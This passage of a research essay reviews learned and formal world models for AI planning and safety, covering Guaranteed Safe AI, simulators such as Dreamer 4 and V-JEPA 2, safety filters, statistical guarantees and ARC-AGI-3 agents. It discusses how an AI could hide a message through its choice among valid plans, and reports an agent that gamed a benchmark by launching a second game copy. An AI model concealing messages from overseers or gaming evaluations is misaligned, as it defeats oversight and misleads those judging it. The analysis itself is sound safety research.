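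Specifying that class is difficult even for software. A different commenter accepts that programmers could prove a program secure against attack, but asks how they would prove that it never harms other software, such as a database with an undiscovered bug that ordinary requests might trigger. The seL4 proof did not need to address this problem because it concerned what others could do to the kernel. For an AI that acts in the world, the question that matters for the worst risks is what the AI could do to others.

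People are harder to model than databases. A reader of Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The essay largely leaves such cases out, recommending the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

It does suggest a way to limit how much information an AI can hide in its answers from the people who read them. If 1,024 delivery plans all pass the safety check, the AI can send a hidden ten-bit message through its choice of plan. If the AI must also prove that its plan is the only one that meets the requirements, it can choose only between giving that plan and giving none, so it can send at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single right answer, so Ammann would also accept a looser limit on how much information the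 choice can carry.

Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis avoids having to model most of the biology. The synthesis machine would make only sequences that carry a regulator's digital signature, and it would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would then cover the signatures and the tamper protection, which people can model well. Buyers would still need a way to confirm that their machine is the one described in the proof, a problem that Dickson raises and ARIA lists as open. A committee would also still have to decide, without a proof, which sequences are safe to sign.

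## What learned neural simulators give to planning and to safety

Learned simulators have given agents large gains in tasks where the agents had little except video to learn from. Engineers also use these simulators for safety, to search for dangerous behaviour and to override risky actions. They can sometimes put a statistical limit on a simulator's errors. Such limits are far weaker than a safety proof needs, but they hold without anyone reading the model. This matters for the second premise, that a proof based on a checked formal model is worth more than evidence from a learned simulator.

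### Practising in a simulated game

To mine a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to cut wood, smelt iron and make progressively better pickaxes. This takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Dreamer learned to do it by playing the real game. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 only on recorded human play, using 2,541 hours of it.

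Once the policy has learned to imitate the recorded players, it practises in the simulator:

1. The simulator starts from a stretch of real recorded play.
2. The policy picks an action, the simulator generates the next compressed frame, and the two keep alternating.
3. A reward model trained on the recordings scores whether the current task is complete, for example crafting an iron pickaxe. Another network estimates the reward still to come after the sequence ends.
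4. The training algorithm makes an action more likely if the result was better than the network had estimated, and less likely if it was worse.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agents in the real game, in 1,000 hour-long episodes that each began in a random world with no equipment.

| Milestone | Imitation from scratch | Imitation starting from the world model | The same, plus practice in the simulator |
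|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The world model helps in two ways. First, a network that has already learned to predict the game is a much better starting point for imitation. Some of that gain may come from extra data, because the agent in the first column trained only on the most relevant recordings. Second, practice after imitation adds 12 percentage points for the iron pickaxe and almost nothing for the easier milestone.

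The best alternative without a world model was an agent that Hafner and colleagues built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on a much larger dataset of text and images. It made an iron pickaxe in 11.2% of episodes, so the planning uplift is about 18 percentage points. The diamond result is less certain because it is based on seven episodes.

The simulator behind these gains reproduces Minecraft only partly. A human player tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier simulator tested. But its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. The policy could still learn useful habits from short sequences, but the short memory would be a more serious problem for safety. If a robot cook's simulator had the same limit, gas left on behind the robot could disappear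 from the simulation after ten seconds.

Other simulators are designed for variety. Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4, generates worlds that nobody has recorded. Hafner and colleagues could not compare it with Dreamer 4 because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Waymo (2026), the driverless-car company, has adapted Genie 3 to produce both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. The adapted model can generate scenes the cars have rarely or never met, including a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo's driving system trains on such scenes. Waymo's announcement does not say how much this training improves the cars' driving, so Dreamer 4 is the stronger evidence that learned simulators help agents.

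Developers also build robot policies directly on video generators. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues report that their system, mimic-video, needs about a tenth as much robot data as a policy built on a model of images and text. The video model has already learned how things move, so the policy only has to learn control from the robot data. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (Li, Kim and Bai, 2026) uses a video model as the planner. The video model generates a video of the task from a written instruction, and another model works out which movements would produce that video.

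### Searching predicted internal states

A planner can also search using a learned simulator when it chooses an action. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on over a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of a clip as compressed internal states rather than pixels. They then used under 62 hours of robot video to train a second network to predict how a robot arm's movements change the internal state.

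The user gives the robot a photograph of the goal, for example a cup in its new position. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

| predicted internal state after the actions − internal state of the goal photograph |

The planner draws 800 candidates at random, keeps the best ones, draws a new batch around those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Planning each action takes 16 seconds.

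Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories absent from the training data. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained to imitate human operators, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. These differences don't cleanly measure planning uplift, because Octo is a different agent with different training.

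A second comparison used the same search method with Cosmos, a simulator that generates video. In one laboratory, the robot never completed the task with Cosmos, but with V-JEPA 2 it succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Part of V-JEPA 2's advantage is speed, since Cosmos needed four minutes per action even though the planner tried only a tenth as many candidates.

V-JEPA 2 is faster partly because it leaves out details that are hard to predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. That suits a planner, but a detail that is hard to predict can also be dangerous, such as a hose cracking without warning. The robot also needed people to supply photographs of intermediate steps and to try several camera positions until they found one that worked. Assran and colleagues note that prediction errors build up over longer sequences, which makes long plans unreliable.

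### When planners exploit errors

A planner picks the action with the best predicted result. An action's predicted result may be good because the action is good, or because the model overestimates it. The more actions the planner compares, the more likely it is to pick one that the model overestimates.

A planner is more likely to be misled by its simulator's errors when it searches more action sequences. Suppose a simulator wrongly predicts a perfect result for one sequence in 100, and a planner examines sequences at random. The chance that it finds at least one of these errors is 1% with one sequence, 63% with 100, and over 99.9% with 800. If no correctly predicted sequence looks as good, the planner will choose a sequence whose result was wrongly predicted.

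Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of such a mistake. They trained a simulator of a small car that had to stay out of a purple area, using recordings in which the car never entered it. When they simulated driving into the area, the simulated car jumped to a safe place. A policy that practised in this simulator could learn to use the purple area as a shortcut.

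The choice of recordings can also make a simulator too optimistic. If every barbecue video in the training data ends with a cooked meal, the simulated igniter will hardly ever fail. To guard against this in Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues taught the policy to imitate sequences that completed a task, but trained the simulator's predictions on an ordinary sample of play. During practice, they also penalised the policy for departing too far from its imitation of the human players. Assran and colleagues limited each of the robot arm's movements to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in their data.

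These precautions keep the agent close to what the recordings show, which also limits how much it can discover. An agent that looks for new strategies has to leave the region where its simulator is most accurate. This is a problem for the fourth premise with either kind of model, since a planner can also exploit a missing rule in a formal model. But someone might notice a missing rule by reading the formal model, whereas people usually find such errors in a neural network by running it.

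### Testing robots in generated video

Developers can use a simulator to test a policy before it controls a real machine. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version of the video generator Veo 2 adapted for a two-armed robot. Given a starting picture and the robot's planned movements, the simulator generates what four cameras would show. The policy uses those pictures to choose its next movements. A person then watches the eight-second video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

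The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then used an image editor to change the scenes, for example adding a soft toy or replacing a banana with an unfamiliar brush, and built the same scenes for real. Across these changes, the best policy's predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The simulator also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would be the hardest change. Yang's *WorldGym* likewise reports a high correlation between success in a learned video simulator and in reality.

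This is good evidence for choosing between policies, but it does not bound the risk of harm. A simulator that halved every success rate would correlate perfectly with reality, and running more trials would not correct the error. In NVIDIA's example, a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9% for its true success rate. With 1,030 trials, the interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. If the trials are simulated, though, the interval is for the success rate in the simulator, and the real rate could be outside it.

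The Gemini Robotics Team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, someone asks the robot to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touches the person's hand. In another, the robot closes a laptop with scissors still on it. The team staged both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way, so these findings don't depend on the simulator's accuracy.

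A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In some generated videos, objects appear out of nowhere, and the simulator has trouble with small objects that touch. Many accidents also take longer than eight seconds to develop.

Waymo also uses its simulator to test unusual situations and to replay real drives with a different decision, for example to check whether a car that gave way could safely have continued. Changing the decision is a causal intervention, so the answer depends on how accurately the model predicts what would have happened. Waymo reports that its simulations stay realistic even when the new route is very different from the recorded one, but a simulation can look realistic and still be wrong, for example if a tornado pushes the car in the wrong direction. The announcement gives no figures for how well simulated drives match real ones.

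Training and testing a driving system in the same simulator can also hide the simulator's mistakes. If simulated elephants always step aside, the system can learn to keep going and will then pass the test. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, so the company could check simulated ordinary traffic against real driving, but it could hardly do the same for simulated elephants.

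### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter is a shield that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one, like the program that keeps the cart from crossing a yellow line. For the cart, engineers could derive a formula by hand for the states in which it has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing. The filter has to act before the cart reaches such a state.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a learned simulator to find these states when nobody can write the formula. One of their tasks is lifting an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The filter is based on this equation:

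V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

Here z is the simulator's internal state and z′ is the state after the next action. The number ℓ(z) is negative if the robot has already failed, and the maximum is over all the actions the robot could take. The value V(z) is therefore negative if the robot has failed or will fail whatever it does. If the value after a proposed action would be too low, the filter replaces the action with the safest one it has learned.

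Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 attempts with the bag, including 1,000 with random movements and 150 with deliberate spills of sweets. They labelled the pictures showing a spill and trained a network to calculate ℓ. They then trained another network to calculate V through trial and error in the simulator, and it avoided many more real spills.

In a simulated car task where they could calculate the right answer exactly, the filter called only 0.3% of states safe when they were not. Harder tasks gave much higher failure rates:

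| Task | Failures without a filter | With a filter | With a filter that avoids unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block from between two others (simulated) | 36% | 20% | Not tested |
| Pull a block out of a stack (simulated) | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Lift an open bag of sweets (real robot) | About 73% | 26.4% | Not tested |

The bag result comes from 15 runs per condition, with a policy that the researchers deliberately trained to lift the bag badly. The filter also made the spills smaller. All but one of the remaining spills lost less than 5% of the sweets, whereas the unfiltered robot often spilled about 85%.

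A failure rate of 20% or more is far too high to guarantee safety. But nobody has a good formal model of loose sweets in a soft bag, so the realistic alternative for this task is no filter.

The first task in the table also shows that safety and planning can be closely connected. The same learned simulator was used to train both the policy and the filter. The filter raised the share of successful lifts from 64% to 80%, because a lift counted as successful only if neither of the other blocks fell over.

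Even in theory, the filter's assurance depends on the simulator's training data. Nakamura and colleagues trained one simulated car on data without right turns, and the filter judged states unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That mistake was cautious, but the purple area led to the opposite mistake. Gaps in the data can therefore make a simulator too pessimistic or too optimistic, whereas engineers design an over-approximation to err only on the side of caution.

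Seo and colleagues tried to deal with this by training several networks to make the same prediction. If the networks disagree too much, the filter treats the state as a failure to be avoided. This produced the 20% failure rate for the stack of blocks, but unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. Another way of measuring uncertainty lowered the failure rate to 18%, but the robot ran out of time in 28% of attempts.

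Networks trained on the same recordings can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery area where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks still agreed, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. If recent errors have been large, it widens the range of possible states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value in that range.

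Cao and Bansal tested their filter in 480 runs with a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they delayed the camera images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best rival filter. But the filter can respond to an error only after observing it, much as a monitor on the cart detects oil only when the cart brakes. They say it does not formally guarantee safety.

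### Statistical guarantees without reading the model

Some researchers combine learned models with guarantees about their errors. A common method is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit for the next one and doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network. Suppose engineers record the largest prediction error in each of 99 test runs and order these errors from smallest to largest. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th.

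The key assumption is exchangeability, which means the new run could just as well have been one of the test runs, so their order carries no information. If the floor becomes oily or the robot gets a new policy, the 5% limit may no longer hold.

With N test runs, this method also cannot give a useful limit that the next error has less than a 1/(N + 1) probability of exceeding. Reducing that probability to 1 in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 runs, so for rare accidents the method is little better than testing the machine itself.

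Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide how much disagreement between networks should count as unfamiliar. Their guarantee limits how often the filter will mistake a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, so it protects mostly against unnecessary interventions. They had no representative sample of unfamiliar situations to calibrate the filter with, so the guarantee does not limit how often it will miss one.

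Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the simulator's error is larger than their filter allows for. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

T is the number of steps, and the researchers choose the other values. α is the target share of large errors, α_traj and α_cal set how strictly they calibrate the largest allowance, and λ controls how quickly the filter adapts. For the simulated arm, they chose α = 0.2, α_traj = 0.1, α_cal = 0.05 and λ = 0.05. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.017, or 31.7%.

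The guarantee thus allows the filter to underestimate the error in almost a third of all steps. By comparison, the cart's engineers needed an error rate of about 0.00000012 per step for a 99% guarantee over one day. Many of the filter's underestimates are harmless, so a third is not the accident rate, but they could also all happen at the most dangerous moments. The safety value V could be wrong even when the error is within the allowance. Cao and Bansal also point out that when the filter intervenes, the robot may make recovery movements that are missing from the test runs, which would violate the exchangeability assumption.

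In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021), Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez compress an environment into a model with a finite number of states, and the original policy into a simpler one. A model checker can then calculate, for example, the probability that this simpler policy reaches an unsafe state. They also use samples from the environment to bound, with high probability, how much the compressed model differs from the environment.

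Suppose the model checker calculates a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the measured difference could add at most 2 in 1,000. The engineers can then justify a bound of 3 in 1,000, subject to the chance that their samples were misleading. The bound applies to the simplified policy in the environment that supplied the samples. If either changes, they have to measure the difference again.

The compressed model is formal, because a model checker can work with it, but it isn't auditable in the sense used for causal models. Its states are groupings that a neural network learned, and they need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as a connected gas bottle. Delgrange and colleagues therefore show that a safety calculation can have a justified link to reality even if people cannot read the model.

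### How much has to be readable

Some of the verification benefit does not depend on people being able to read the model. A video generated by a learned simulator can show a robot grabbing blocks too close to people's hands, and a test with props can confirm that the robot does this. When failures happen often and under familiar conditions, people can measure the simulator's errors directly. A readable model with an unmeasured error may even be worse than an unreadable one whose errors have been measured.

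Readability matters more when conditions change. Suppose two teams have each modelled the cart and tested it only on dry floors. One has a learned simulator with a very small measured error. The other has a formal model with a line that states the weakest braking rate. Someone reading that line can ask about oil, test the brakes on an oily surface and change the number. If the proof still holds, it covers every journey at the new braking rate. The team with the simulator can also think of oil, but it then has to record new journeys, probably retrain the network and measure its errors again.

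It might be enough to make only the simulator's conditions of use readable, for example "dry, level floors at up to 4 metres per second". But people first have to discover which conditions matter. V-JEPA 2's sensitivity to camera position suggests the important ones may not be obvious to someone who knows robots but not the network.

Rare accidents provide the best argument for a readable model. Engineers could bound the robot cook's risk of leaving gas on by testing the igniter and the knob separately, without ever seeing the full accident. The bound would assume that the two failures are independent, and other people could dispute that assumption. A learned simulator might generate the same accident, but confirming how often it really happens would take either many thousands of real trials or a separate argument about igniters and knobs, which would itself be a small formal model.

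The second premise is therefore mostly right about rare accidents and changed conditions, provided people can find the important mistakes in the formal model. It is weaker for common failures, where measured errors can be enough, and it doesn't help with the bag of sweets until somebody can write a suitable model. The worst risks from advanced AI would be rare and unlike anything in the recordings, which favours readable assumptions. But for most of those risks, nobody has yet written a formal model that people could check.

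## How much readable world models help agents plan

The third premise is that a formal model helps an agent plan less than a learned simulator built with the same effort. In games with exact rules, experiments mostly contradict this, because agents plan very well with readable code. Learned methods still do better at controlling walking robots and fine hand movements. When a strong agent can experiment freely, giving it the rules often adds little, because it can work out what it needs by itself.

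Most of these experiments use code world models, which are readable and exact, but their writers aim for accuracy rather than caution. A coarse model built for a safety proof would probably help an agent less than the results below suggest.

### Writing the rules of a game as code

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, describe how an agent at Google DeepMind builds a model of a game it has never played:

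1. The agent plays five complete games at random and records every position, legal move and reward.
2. A language model reads the recordings and the written rules. It then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, calculate the next position and detect the end of the game.
3. A program turns each recorded move into tests. If the code fails one, the language model receives the error message and writes a new version.
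4. Once the code passes every test, or the language model has used up its attempts, a search algorithm uses the code to choose moves.

Suppose the game is Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns that hold six discs each. The language model might write this function:

```
def legal_moves(height):      # height[c] = discs in column c
    return [c for c in range(7) if height[c] <= 6]
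```

The sign should be `<`, because this version allows a seventh disc in a full column. If a column filled up in one of the recorded games, a test fails and the language model can correct the sign. Otherwise, the code passes its tests with the mistake still in it. Aguilar Martín's faulty game models passed their tests for the same reason and then lost games.

To choose a move, the search algorithm uses the code to simulate 1,000 continuations, concentrating on the moves that have gone well so far. It scores a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game ten times, or by using a scoring function that the language model also wrote.

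Card games need another function, because a player can't see the other players' hands. This function takes what one player saw and returns a guess at the full history of the game, including the deal. A test replays the guessed history through the code and checks that it produces the same observations. A history that passes could have happened, but it may be unlikely.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the agent on ten two-player games. They invented four of them, including variants of chess and noughts and crosses, so that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that wrote the code, could not have seen them in training. In nine of the games, planning with this code did at least as well as letting Gemini 2.5 Pro pick its own moves from the same rules and recordings.

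The Gin rummy result, one of the nine, is weak evidence about planning. The game has complicated scoring, and the code still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 calls to the language model. The agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a legal move in time.

The comparison also can't separate the benefit of the world model from that of the search algorithm, since one side had both. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well behind the best models, so its weakness at choosing moves directly is mostly of historical interest. More important for dual use, Lehrach and colleagues also gave the search algorithm the games' real code instead of the AI-written model, and in the five games without hidden information, neither version clearly beat the other. For games this simple, an AI can write a model that is as useful to a planner as the real rules, so keeping the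 rules secret would protect very little.

### Adding chance and causes

Most real uncertainty doesn't have known odds the way dice and shuffled cards do. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by combining code with a causal graph. The code covers what is certain, for example that buying an oven reduces the owner's money by the oven's price. The graph covers the rest, for example with an arrow from customer satisfaction to the number of customers. For each uncertain variable, a neural network learns the range of likely values from recorded data.

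A language model proposes several graphs after reading a description of the business. A search procedure then adds and removes arrows at random, looking for a graph with a high score:

score = fit − λ₁ × |E| / |V|² + λ₂ × log p

Here "fit" is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the recorded data. |E| is the number of arrows and |V| the number of variables, so the second term penalises complicated graphs. The number p is the probability that the language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the arrows agree with the description. The researchers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

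In a simulated coffee shop, the search found that satisfied customers attract more customers on the same day, which the description had not mentioned. It also added a false arrow to the graph between the stocks of coffee and milk, a mistake that someone who knows coffee shops could spot by looking at it.

Lymperopoulos and colleagues then had planners use different versions of the model to run the coffee shop and a harder simulated theme park for 50 days.

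| World model | Money left in the coffee shop | Theme parks that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Code and causal graph | 9,951 | 95% |
| Each variable predicted separately | 4,853 | 29% |
| Variables linked in a random chain | 988 | 47% |
| Graph found without the language model's help | 1,670 | Not tested |
| Language model predicts the next state | Not tested | 27% |

All four versions predicted the coffee shop about equally well, with a typical error of between 126 and 133 for the shop's money. One day there is much like the day before, so a model can predict ordinary days without representing what causes what. Planning requires predicting the effects of changes, and only the causal graph did that reliably. Comparing the models by their accuracy on ordinary days would not have revealed this advantage.

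The theme park also allows a rare comparison of a partly readable model with a neural network, in this case a language model, that predicts the next state by itself. The readable model did much better, partly because it was faster. It took about 11 seconds to predict one step, compared with 222 seconds for the language model, and both planners had about an hour per action. The language model had also not been trained on the park and received only a few examples with each question. A neural simulator trained on plenty of park data might have done better, but the 84 recorded runs were not much data to train one.

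CASSANDRA needs someone to sort the variables into certain and uncertain ones beforehand, and its graph for the theme park covers only six uncertain variables. People can read the graph's arrows but not the neural networks attached to them.

### Giving an agent the true rules

A planner runs a world model, but an AI agent that understands code can also read it. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the source code of various games and simulated robots to Codex, an OpenAI coding agent that can read, write and run programs. Codex, using the model GPT-6 Astra, had to write a program that would act well in each environment.

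The source code contained the environment's true rules, including the reward formula, so Codex had a world model with no errors and did not have to infer one from data. In the 16 tasks that allowed practice, it could also test its programs for up to 1,600 episodes. The finished program ran without the language model and received only the observations that competing policies received.

The competitors learned by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Some were model-free, meaning they used no world model. Others, such as Dreamer 4's predecessor DreamerV3, learned a neural simulator.

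Codex's programs beat the model-free method in 15 of the 16 tasks and usually needed far less practice. The table shows how many environment steps each method took to reach a set target.

| Task | Model-free method | DreamerV3 | Codex with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and unlock a door | Never reached | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Find a goal in four connected rooms | Never reached | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
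| Land a spacecraft without wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Walk on two legs | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

On the door task, Codex needed less than 1/200 as much practice as DreamerV3. But this comparison leaves out the work of the programmers who wrote the environments and the computation needed to run GPT-6 Astra. For a power grid or a warehouse, somebody would have to write the source code first.

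Exact rules helped less with movement. Codex reduced practice only slightly on the two-legged walker, and DreamerV3 ended with higher scores on both walking tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that could not practise and had only a fixed set of recordings. Codex averaged 59.9 on simulated running and walking, compared with 80.6 for the best conventional method. It averaged 17.4 against 34.8 with a simulated robot hand, but scored 176.9 against 62.0 in mazes.

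The programs may explain the difference. In a StarCraft battle, one rule makes a soldier retreat when an enemy swordsman comes within 2.8 units, then return to attack. Such a rule is easy to state and to derive from the code, while the equations that govern a robot's joints lead less directly to a good way of walking.

### The same agent without the source code

To find out what the source code contributed, Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks with the same agent, Codex, but gave it only a description of the task and the public documentation. Codex could still practise. The comparison therefore comes close to measuring planning uplift.

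The source code improved the score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. Most of the differences were small, and with three runs per task, chance could explain several of them. The next table adds two tests in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete four jobs such as moving a kettle. In these tests, the agent had recordings but could not practise.

| Task | Measure | Without source code | With source code |
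|---|---|---|---|
| Four grid puzzles | Success | 100% | 100% |
| Four StarCraft battles | Wins | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Landing a spacecraft without wind | Score | 291.4 | 289.6 |
| Walking on two legs | Score | 236.0 | 295.6 |
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | Jobs done | 60.8% | 84.3% |
| Kitchen, few successful demonstrations | Jobs done | 40.9% | 96.2% |

Codex beat the model-free competitor in 15 of the 16 practice tasks both with and without the source code. This success therefore came mostly from the agent's ability to try things and understand the results, not from the readable world model.

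The result was very different in the kitchen, where the share of attempts in which the robot completed all four jobs rose from 3% to 92% when the recordings contained few successful examples. The rewards in the recordings showed that the robot had finished a job but not which one. For example, two recordings had the same reward at step 60, but the next job the robot finished was a burner in one and the kettle in the other. The source code contained the exact test for each job, so Codex could sort the recorded movements by object and reuse the right ones.

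An equally accurate neural simulator would have been less convenient. Codex could have run it and watched the kettle move, but it would have had to experiment to find out how far the kettle had to move to count. An AI agent can extract what it needs from a world model that is readable enough for a person to audit.

Source code can save an agent steps even when it doesn't raise the success rate. In the task with four connected rooms, Codex always reached the goal with or without the source code, but it needed 28.4 actions on average with the code and 34.4 without it. The code showed that every inner wall has exactly one opening, so once Codex had seen that opening, it could stop exploring the rest of the wall.

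These comparisons may understate how much access to source code helps. The environments are popular public benchmarks, so GPT-6 Astra may have been trained on their code and used some of it even when the code wasn't provided. The grid puzzles were also too easy to show any difference in success, since both versions solved all of them.

Accurate rules do not guarantee a good plan, however. Zhang and colleagues started with a program written for battles of eight soldiers against nine. They let Codex revise it once for battles of other sizes, and Codex could read the source code but not practice. The revised program won 94% of battles with ten soldiers against eleven, 14% with five against six, and none with 27 against 30. The rules were equally accurate each time, but the agent could not foresee all their consequences just by reading them.

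Zhang and colleagues also removed the intermediate rewards from seven tasks, leaving only feedback on whether the agent had succeeded. The model-free methods then failed completely in the StarCraft battles, while Codex still won every time on three of the four maps. On the fourth, its win rate fell from 85% to 56%. This fits the idea that readable rules matter most when feedback is scarce, but Codex had the source code throughout, so some of its success may again be due to the agent rather than the code.

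### Games that come without rules

Zhang's agent started with a perfect world model, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar place has to build its own. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests this with short games on a coloured grid. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is. Its score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the number people took when they first saw the game. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people did.

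Language models initially scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on games that are not public. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) reports 58.12% with GPT-5.5 and 41.29% with the older GPT-5.4 on the 25 public games. The public games are easier, so the difference between GPT-5.5's two scores does not measure how much Rodionov's method helped.

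Rodionov's agent writes a Python program that describes the game and updates it while playing. After each change, a verifier replays every recorded move through the program and compares the predicted picture with the real one, cell by cell. The agent regularly has to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules. It then uses the program to plan, and carries out the plan one action at a time. If the game does something the program did not predict, the agent stops the plan and looks for the mistake.

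In an early version of the experiment, one agent appears to have found a shortcut by starting a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves that did not count towards its score. The agent was supposed to build its own world model, but the copy served as a perfect one. Rodionov blocked this shortcut and discarded the affected results.

### Adding modelling, simplification and verification one at a time

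The first experiment could not show which part of the method mattered. In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent:

- **Text:** the agent keeps a written description of the game.
- **Program:** it must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and a planner.
- **Simplified program:** it also receives regular instructions to simplify the program.
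- **Verified program:** it also receives templates and a verifier, and must reproduce every recorded picture exactly.

All four versions could write and run short programs at any time, so the text version could use code but did not have to maintain a lasting simulator. Each version played each of the 25 public games once in every setting.

| Language model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified program | Verified program |
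|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings, by up to 7.7 points. Maintaining a simulator takes time the agent could spend on the game, and a wrong simulator can mislead it. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may not have understood the game well enough to identify what to simplify.

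The verified version came first every time, but its lead over plain text varied from 2.3 to 13.1 points. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computing, by Rodionov's measure. Its advantage might come from the templates as well as the verifier, because it introduced both together. Each agent played each game only once, so luck affects the smaller differences. In one game, the verified version scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, but 85.9% at lower effort.

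A better language model raised the score more consistently. The average across the four versions rose from 34.4% in the weakest setting to 72.5% in the strongest.

Rodionov then tried a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slightly improved setup. At maximum effort, the text version completed every level and scored 96.0%, while the verified version scored 98.8% but used more than three times as much computing. At the next lower effort setting, the text version left five levels unfinished and scored 92.3%, while the verified version scored 99.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included information about them. Still, an agent with only a written description could evidently play these games well.

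Other teams had similar success with programs in the same month. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had language models write each game as a program, test it against past moves and use it to plan. They scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on those games in ARC Prize's standard setup.

Rodionov's text version achieved most of the 82-point gain without having to maintain a program, so the gain can't be credited entirely to the programs. Memory was part of the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. An agent that forgets what it has worked out will benefit from writing it down in almost any form, including a program.

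### Stronger agents make their own models

By September, the best agents no longer needed instructions to build a world model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the non-public games when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features switched on. At maximum effort with those features, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

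Astra's notes were a kind of world model. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers stood for coloured parts and their lengths. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote simulators and planners for individual games without being given a design. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

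The newest scores are close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. Smaller models score much lower, with 5.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

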